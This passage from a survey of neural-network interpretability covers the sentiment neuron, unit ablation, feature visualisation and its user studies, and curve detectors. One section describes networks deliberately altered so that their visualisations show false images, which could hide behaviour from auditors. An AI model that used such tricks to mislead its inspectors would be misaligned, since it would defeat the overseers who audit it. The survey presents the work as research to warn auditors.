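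To find out what the network had learned, they ran labelled reviews through it, took the values of all 4,096 cells at the end of each review, and trained a simple classifier to predict from those values whether the review was positive. They penalised large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful cells towards zero, and found that one cell's weight stood out from the rest.

On IMDB film reviews, this cell's values formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off between the groups classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 cells. Radford and colleagues concluded that almost all the information the network retains about sentiment is in this one cell's value.

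Radford and colleagues also fixed the cell at 1 or −1 for every character while the network generated reviews. The positive setting produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and the negative setting produced "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise. They suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

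The intervention provides direct evidence that the network uses the unit, which high accuracy in a separate classifier can't provide. But Radford and colleagues published only a sample of the generated reviews and did not report how often it worked.

The researchers could only speculate about why a single cell tracks sentiment. Knowing a reviewer's opinion helps predict the next words, which explains why the network would represent it at all. Sentiment may be concentrated in one cell because the LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, as the rectifier acts on each unit of an image network.

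### Selectivity and ablation

A unit can match a concept without being important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. For each unit, they calculated its mean activation for its favourite class, μ_max, and for all the other classes together, μ_rest. The unit's class selectivity is

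(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit's selectivity is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. If a unit's mean activation is 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else, its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the increase in error (0.095). In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing a more selective unit tended to increase the error less (a correlation of −0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

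Removing units harmed networks that had memorised random labels more than networks that had learned real ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, it harmed the five that did best on new images less than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them, or finding the images that activate them most, could be misleading.

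They acknowledged that their work had an important limit because it measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects wheels could help recognise cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity might be modest even if it detected wheels perfectly.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of the damage from removing a unit. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class contributes 1/365 of the average, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

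Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most, although it caused a smaller drop in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

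The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer and removed random directions, which was just as likely to damage some class by chance, but the largest losses were smaller than those from removing units. The two sets of experiments are compatible because removing a single unit hardly affects the average but can do a lot of damage to a few classes.

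In 2020, Bau and colleagues strengthened this case by choosing important units with one set of images and measuring the damage from removing them with another. The four units in VGG-16 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effects of removing different sets of units from the layer. Ski-resort accuracy measures how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would give 50%.

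| Units removed | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for other scenes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%. Units that were important for many classes also tended to match human concepts best.

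The same team switched units on and off in a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 units that matched trees removed more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on units for doors replaced a window with a door, but did not add a door to the sky. These units affect what the network draws, but their effect depends on the surrounding picture.

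Two papers from 2019 give some support to each side. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, concluded that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network performs on new data. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. The disagreement is largely about whether a network that fails on bedrooms but not on other scenes has lost something important. For finding out what a unit does, the specific failure is more informative than the network's average performance.

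### Removing the sentiment neuron

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the claim that the sentiment neuron holds nearly all the network's information about sentiment. They ran Radford and colleagues' trained network on four sets of reviews. For each set, they trained one classifier on all the cells, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone.

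| Set of reviews | All cells | Sentiment neuron removed | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron barely changes accuracy, and on the first set it slightly improves it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen cells, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. So the neuron does not hold almost all of the information about sentiment, but it is still exceptional, since it takes about 100 typical cells to match it.

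Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the inputs to a separate classifier, which they then retrained. They left the language model intact, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model depends on the neuron. Radford and colleagues tested the model's own use of it by fixing its value during generation. Together, the results suggest that the neuron influences the text the model generates and that many other neurons carry overlapping information.

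Donnelly and Roegiest also showed that the cell values at the end of a review can be a poor summary of the whole. Adding the word "Wonderful" to every review in the Stanford set reduced the accuracy of the all-cells classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding one word made little difference on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. Averaging the cell values over the whole review largely solved this problem. This weakness fits Radford and colleagues' earlier description of the neuron as tracking local sentiment through the text.

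Later research moved from single neurons to directions in activation space. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of large language models, one direction captures most of the information about sentiment across many tasks, and that intervening on it changes the models' output. Sentiment remains one of the better-supported examples of an interpretable feature, although the original claim about a single neuron was too strong.

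### Matching scores that pass basic checks

All these results depend on how researchers measure the match between a unit and a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such measures and illustrates the problem with six pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds only to the first three, so the right label is "pet". The table shows how three measures score four possible labels.

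| Label | Share of active images that fit the label (recall) | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, recall is as high for the label "animal", which is too broad, as it is for "pet". Precision is as high for "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three measures, only IoU is highest for "pet" alone.

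Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the extra labels test makes it too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. Five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds). The researchers regard passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a measure is reliable.

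The difference between a unit's mean activation on images with the concept and on images without it is a common measure that failed. If a concept is rare, deleting half of its labels at random hardly changes either mean, so the score stays almost the same. The selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues also compares two means, so it may have a similar weakness when there are many classes.

Network Dissection's IoU score passes, which supports the rotation result. The 2014 labelling by crowd workers is weaker evidence, because it measured only how many of a unit's top images fitted a label. This measure, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall and Zhou and colleagues called precision, can't detect labels that are too broad. For example, each of the scene network's six lamp detectors responded to a particular kind of lamp, but the label "lamp" would get a perfect score for all of them.

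## Images synthesised to excite a unit, and tests of whether they explain it

A matching score can only detect concepts that someone has already labelled. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, needs no labels because it synthesises an image that excites a chosen unit. These images are among the best-known evidence that image networks learn interpretable features. From 2020 onwards, researchers tested how well people could predict a unit's behaviour after seeing such images, and found that the images helped but that ordinary photographs helped at least as much.

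### Climbing the gradient of one unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began with the usual practice of collecting the images that activate a unit most. This leaves open how many images to keep, what they have in common and which part of each one matters. They dropped the restriction to existing images and looked instead for

x* = the input x that maximises h(θ, x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

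Here h is the unit's total before its non-linear function, θ stands for all the network's weights and biases, and ‖x‖ is the length of the input as a vector of pixel values. Activation maximisation adjusts the input while holding the weights fixed, and training does the reverse. Without the limit on length, one could often raise the activation just by increasing the image's contrast.

For a unit in the first layer, the answer is already known. Its total is w·x plus a constant, which is largest when x points the same way as the weights w. If w = (3, 4) and ρ = 10, the best input is (6, 8), with w·x = 50. The picture is therefore the unit's kernel. Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues climbed the gradient:

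1. Start with random pixel values.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how the activation would change with each pixel.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ, the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat until the activation stops growing noticeably.

This kind of procedure can get stuck at a local maximum. To check for this, Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images for each unit, in networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each finished pattern on the other units in the layer and found that it mostly excited the unit they had made it for. Deconvolution pictures later turned out to lack this specificity.

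With patches 20 pixels wide, the nine starts no longer all led to the same image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked before only because small patches and digits are so simple. InceptionV1 classifies images with more than 100 times as many pixels as the larger patches.

### The face and cat neurons

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford used the method on a much larger network, which they presented in 2012. They trained it without labels on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The training objective was to reconstruct each frame from the network's hidden units while keeping most of those units nearly inactive. The network had a billion adjustable weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

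To look for a face detector, the researchers mixed 13,026 photographs of faces with 23,974 other images. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated the faces from the rest. They repeated this for human bodies and cats' faces, with the same proportion of matching images. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

| Classifier | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
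|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as templates | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images inflates these results. However, the untrained network had the same advantage and barely beat always answering "no", so training accounts for most of the difference. The face neuron makes about half as many errors as this baseline. The cat neuron makes only about a quarter fewer errors than the baseline and still misclassifies one image in four, so the name "cat neuron" overstates its accuracy.

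A control experiment supports the claim that the face neuron learned from faces. Le and colleagues retrained the network after removing every training frame in which a standard program detected a face. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template.

They also used optimisation to find the input of length 1 that most excited the face neuron, and it was recognisably a face. They noted that this method can stop at a local maximum, and that the top test images can reflect noise. Here the synthesised image, the top test images and the measured accuracy all supported the same label, which is much better evidence than the synthesised image alone.

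### Why large classifiers give noise

Simonyan and colleagues were the first to apply activation maximisation to ImageNet classifiers. They visualised whole classes by looking for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the network's score for class c and λ sets the penalty for large pixel values. They used the raw score instead of the probability that the network calculates from all the scores, because a probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. If two classes both have a score of 5, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the rival's score to 0 raises the probability of the other class to 99%, although nothing in the image looks more like that class.

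Their images often showed several aspects of an object at once. But plain optimisation on a large classifier mostly produces noise and meaningless fine patterns, as *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed for InceptionV1. After enough steps, some of what the unit detects appears in the image, but the fine patterns dominate.

An image synthesised to excite a unit can do so without containing any visible shape, partly because it has so many pixels. A colour image for InceptionV1 has about 150,000 pixel values. If each changes very slightly in the direction that raises the activation, the effects can add up to a large activation. For the same reason, a tiny change to a photograph can make a classifier label it an ostrich.

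The network's design adds its own regular patterns to the synthesised image. Suppose a layer applies a kernel three pixels wide at every second pixel. One copy covers pixels 1 to 3 and the next covers 3 to 5. Pixel 3 feeds two copies and pixel 2 feeds only one, so the gradient tends to be larger at every other pixel. In two dimensions, this produces a checkerboard. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this was an important part of the explanation for the noise, but acknowledged that they did not fully understand it.

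### Making the images readable

Researchers spent several years finding constraints that would remove the noise. A frequency penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real detail. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only one, so the penalty is higher for fine stripes than for a clean edge, and lower still for a smooth grey. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such constraints and produced more recognisable images than any one of them had.

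Another way to reduce the noise is to shift the image randomly by a few pixels before each step. Patterns that depend on the exact position of every pixel then lose their effect, but the network still recognises an eye that has moved two pixels to the left. In each of 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

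Researchers also changed which numbers the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In the Fourier parameterisation, the program adjusts a coefficient for each wave instead of a value for each pixel. Coarse waves are much stronger in photographs, so the program scales the waves to give the coefficients of typical photographs equal energy at every frequency.

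Suppose a coarse wave is typically ten times as strong as a fine one, so the program multiplies its coefficient by 10 when it draws the image. Changing the coefficient then has ten times the effect on the image, which makes its gradient ten times as large. With plain gradient steps, the coarse wave therefore grows 100 times as fast as a fine wave with the same effect on the unit. The scaling doesn't change which images excite the unit most, but the optimisation takes a different route and may end at a different local maximum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the scaling mainly speeds up the optimisation or also steers it away from noisy local maxima.

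The strongest constraint is a learned prior, such as a second network trained to generate realistic images. The program searches only among images the generator can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which parts reflect the unit and which come from the generator. Every constraint has some of this trade-off. With no constraint, the program produces noise, and if the constraint allows only real photographs, the method becomes a search for dataset examples.

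### Several pictures of one unit

Because a single optimised image can miss other inputs that excite the unit just as much, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images together and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they calculated how strongly every pair of channels i and j in a layer is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ a_i · a_j, summed over all positions

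The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these tables, added up over all pairs of images:

C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b)

Here a and b are two images in the set. If both contain the same textures and shapes, their tables are similar and the term is low. Maximising the term together with the unit's activation makes the images differ more from each other.

Synthesising several varied images instead of one changed the interpretation of one unit. The single image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better label. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, including a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. The term that pushes the images to differ can also mislead, because it can add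 unrelated details such as eyes.

The method can visualise any direction in a layer as easily as a single unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than units did. This agrees with the rotation test in Network Dissection. They also added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, and the image for the combined direction was a black-and-white mosaic. This resembles the vector arithmetic used for word analogies.

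### DeepDream

The best-known images from this line of research came from amplifying whole layers, and they spread mainly as art. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) first used the usual method of synthesising images from noise, for classes such as "banana". They found that this worked only if they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

They then gave the network a photograph, chose a layer and strengthened whatever that layer already detected. In its simplest form, this means maximising the sum of the squares of the layer's activations:

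Σ a_i²

The gradient of a_i² is proportional to a_i, so a unit with an activation of 3 is pushed three times as strongly as a unit with an activation of 1. If part of a cloud slightly activates units for birds, the first steps make the cloud look more like a bird. This activates those units more, until a detailed bird appears. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced animals and buildings. Two weeks later the team released the code, in a post that named it DeepDream.

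DeepDream images show roughly how complex a layer's features are, and they fit the progression from edges to objects that Zeiler and Fergus had described. The images reveal little about any single unit, because hundreds of units contribute to each image and the starting photograph affects which ones dominate.

### What such an image shows and leaves out

The usual argument for synthesised images is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what is only correlated with its response. The images for the class "dumbbell" in *Inceptionism* always included a muscular arm. Photographs of people lifting dumbbells could not have shown whether the network used the arm, because dumbbells and arms nearly always appear together in them. In the synthesised images, the arm was there because adding it raised the network's score for "dumbbell". Mordvintsev and colleagues inferred that the network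 had not fully separated dumbbells from the arms that hold them, perhaps because it had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm.

This argument holds for plain optimisation, which adds only what raises the activation, but it is weaker for the readable images people look at, because penalties, diversity terms and learned priors also affect what appears in them.

Even a perfect image of what excites a unit most would leave out much of the unit's behaviour. Suppose one unit's response to some property t is 1 − t² and another's is 1 − t⁸. Both responses peak at t = 0, so the units have the same optimal input. But at t = 0.7, the first response has fallen to 0.51 and the second only to 0.94. The optimal input doesn't show this difference, and it gives no direct information about moderate activations or about ordinary images that look nothing like it.

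### Predicting activations from pictures

Until 2020, people judged these images mostly by how convincing they looked. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the images improve people's predictions of what activates a channel in InceptionV1. For each question, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel and nine that activated it least. They then had to say which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel. The reference images were either synthesised by the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet.

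In one experiment, ten people answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were on average 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and they were more confident in them. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment, where 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. It remained when Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating reference image, with accuracy of about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

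Neither participants' expertise nor the choice of units explained the gap. People familiar with image networks did no better than lay people, and accuracy was not significantly higher for units researchers had picked because they looked interpretable than for randomly chosen ones. The second result is evidence against the common suspicion that published feature visualisations show only the best cases.

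People who saw the synthetic images did much better than chance, so the images do carry information about the unit. But photographs had an advantage, because the images in the questions were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it responds to natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this task, but it doesn't show that synthetic images contain less information about the unit. The questions were also as easy as possible, since they paired images from the two extremes of a channel's activations. Borowski and colleagues admitted that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly.

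### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should be most useful for predicting how changing an image affects the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) adapted Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test for human participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square 90 pixels wide covering a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

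The researchers recruited 323 people online and compared five kinds of reference images, with 50 people in each group after quality checks.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | about 68% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

All the kinds of reference image helped a little, and the differences between them were not significant, so synthetic images had no special advantage in showing causes. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of 68% means they knew it for 36% of the questions, compared with 20% for people who saw no references.

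People can do better than chance without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. Carelessness can't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

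Accuracy also varied widely between units. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but little better than chance on many others. As in Zeiler and Fergus's test, covering a square of the image can't isolate every cause of a unit's response. This limits how high anyone could score, but the limit is the same for all the reference images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) adopted the same task to test MACO, a visualisation method for networks where the 2017 method works poorly. The test showed 191 people two differently occluded copies of each photograph.

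### Larger models and less extreme images

A larger network has more units to share its features among, so each unit might be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with Borowski and colleagues' task. They compared nine image networks, from InceptionV1 (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). The training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

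With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old by then. Photographs worked better than synthetic images for every network, including one trained to resist adversarial changes. Synthetic images worked better for that network than for an ordinary network of the same design, as one would expect if such changes cause the noise.

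Zimmermann and colleagues also tested how much people learn about less extreme activations. They kept the same reference images but chose the two photographs in each question from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range. Moving from the maximum to around the 99th percentile was enough to reduce accuracy sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The distribution of activations was smooth, with no sign of a separate group of extreme images that might follow different rules. People who can recognise what excites a unit most may therefore understand little about how it responds to the other 99% of images.

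The comparison between networks is less secure than the comparison between kinds of reference image. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what excites it. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, rather than the expected 50%, because participants could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

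Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. They also tested directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the direction, and maps of where it was active in each. They then either clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph or described what it detects.

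The clicks needed a fair scale, since hitting the active area by chance is easier if that area is large. Let p be the share of the photograph that is less active than the clicked point, and p_μ the share that is less active than average. For a click on an area of above-average activity, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

If 80% of the photograph has below-average activity and someone clicks on a point more active than 95% of it, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.20 = 0.875. A click on a point of exactly average activity always scores 0.5. The table gives the median scores as percentages and participants' confidence in their written descriptions.

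| Model | Training | Score for clicks | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 3.68 |

The four models trained without category labels are general-purpose models that many applications now build on. All four scored below ViT-B, which is the same size, in both tasks. How well a model performed on other tasks did not predict how interpretable it was. Directions that were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks, so feeling that you understand a feature is poor evidence that you do. Since everyone saw photographs, maps and synthetic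 images together, the study does not show how much the synthetic images contributed.

### Networks altered to give false pictures

People may fail to learn from a picture that is accurate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the picture itself can be wrong, and built networks in which it was. They started with two output units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for something else, such as doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and connected these units to a new unit A:

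B = max(0, D − k · E)

C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D, the doughnut unit, or F, the original feather unit. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit, A, equals F and responds to feathers as the original does. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The optimisation therefore follows the gradient of the doughnut unit and produces an image of a doughnut.

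Every stage of the optimisation, from noise to the finished picture, looks different from a photograph, so the classifier could easily tell them apart and was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues made the visualisation of every unit in the last layer show another unit's picture, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualisations show a chosen pattern, such as the Mona Lisa, by replacing D with a unit whose weights contained it.

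Geirhos and colleagues altered a network in a different way, which required no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more than any photograph does, so they added units with a bias so negative that no photograph could activate them. The added units became active only at the extreme activations that optimisation reaches, and they then determined the synthesised image. In one layer of ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

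These networks matter to anyone auditing a model by looking at such pictures, because the developer could alter the model to hide something. They are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, since nothing in ordinary training would favour a circuit that detects visualisations. To test ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that synthetic and natural images of the same class produce in each layer. If a synthetic image of a cat excites the "cat" output for the usual reasons, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processed the two kinds of image along largely different paths.

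This explains why an image can strongly excite a unit and still be a poor guide to the photographs that excite it. The label people would give the image may still be right. A drawing and a photograph of a cat might also activate different intermediate units, even though both show a cat. The 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that the synthesised images often do help people identify which photographs excite a unit.

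Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualisation can be guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. The result generalises the example of the two units with the same peak. Knowing where a function is highest is not enough to infer its values elsewhere with certainty, unless one already knows a lot about its form. The method may still usually work on networks that come from ordinary training. To find out how often it does, experiments must compare the picture with other evidence about the unit.

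### New ways of making the images

Recent methods try to produce images that are both readable and faithful to the network. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, changed the direction of each step. For a given input x, a network with rectifiers acts like a table of weights W(x), apart from constant terms, because each rectifier is either open or closed. The score for an output direction u is then

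u · W(x)x = (W(x)ᵀu) · x

so the vector W(x)ᵀu plays the same role as the weights of a first-layer unit. In a network of rectifiers, this vector is the same as the gradient, and it changes abruptly whenever a rectifier opens or closes. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the sharp switch with a gradual one when calculating the step. A unit with a total of −0.1 normally passes nothing back, and one with a total of 0.1 passes everything. With a typical softened switch, they would pass back about 46% and 54%.

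Ten steps in this direction, with no penalties or random shifts, added clear parts of a chosen class to a photograph, such as ostrich necks and beaks where there had been no ostrich. Ordinary gradient steps mostly added noise. Across three networks, four ways of using the gradient and five automatic measures of quality, the new direction did better in 46 of 60 comparisons.

The new method's pictures clearly change with the chosen class, unlike those from guided backpropagation. But these measurements of class scores don't show whether people would understand a hidden unit better.

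Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, addressed the missing moderate activations. They argue that optimised images stray too far from photographs, while collections of top examples depend on an arbitrary cut-off. Instead of looking for the highest peak, they sample images with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours high activations. Suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0, 9% have an activation of 1 and 1% have an activation of 2. With β = 2, these groups make up about 43%, 31% and 26% of the sample. Strong activations become much more common, but weaker ones remain. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of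 natural images by a standard measure of difference.

Zhou and colleagues draw their samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and they tested the method on features of DINOv3. The diffusion model is itself a learned prior, so it has the same problem as earlier learned priors. A generated image may contain details that the feature does not need, only because such details are common in photographs.

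## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

A synthesised image is better evidence of what a unit detects when other evidence agrees with it. In 2020 a team at OpenAI collected such evidence for ten units of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. They combined most of the methods that earlier researchers had used separately, and added drawings of artificial curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) still described these units as probably the best characterised in the network.

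### Three claims and the choice of curves

The study belonged to a programme that Olah and colleagues had set out in March 2020 as three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
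3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also prove wrong. They described the evidence for their own third claim, universality, as anecdotal. They wrote that if universality proved false, the programme could continue, but researchers might have to concentrate on a few important networks.

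Olah and colleagues also wanted people to judge interpretability research as they would natural science, by whether its statements about a network are true. Benchmarks and user studies instead measure whether a method is useful. Statements about a whole network are hard to test, but someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

Curves suited this programme because they lie between edges, which almost everyone accepted that the first layer of an image network detects, and features such as ears or faces, whose reported detectors many researchers doubted. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and the curve units are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels. InceptionV1 was not explicitly trained to detect curves, and finding them in all kinds of photographs is hard for conventional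 computer vision, so a unit that can do it has learned something substantial.

### Four meanings of "curve detector"

Nick Cammarata, who had helped write the essay, studied the curve units with Olah and four others, and they published the results later in 2020. The curve units are ten of the 480 units in layer 3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

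Olah and colleagues had noticed that people often argued about meaningful units without clear words for the difference between, say, an object detector and a detector for a texture that usually accompanies the object. Cammarata's team considered it fairly easy to show that curves are present when one of these units is strongly active. They separated four claims that go further:

- **Causality:** the unit responds to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to appear with them.
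- **Generality:** it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
- **Purity:** it has no significant second function. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.
- **Family:** the ten units together cover all orientations.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. For example, a unit that responded to every curve at its preferred angle and also to dogs' ears would satisfy generality but not purity.

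The team did its most detailed work on a single unit, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b), because some experiments needed a lot of manual labour.

### Synthesised images and the range of activations

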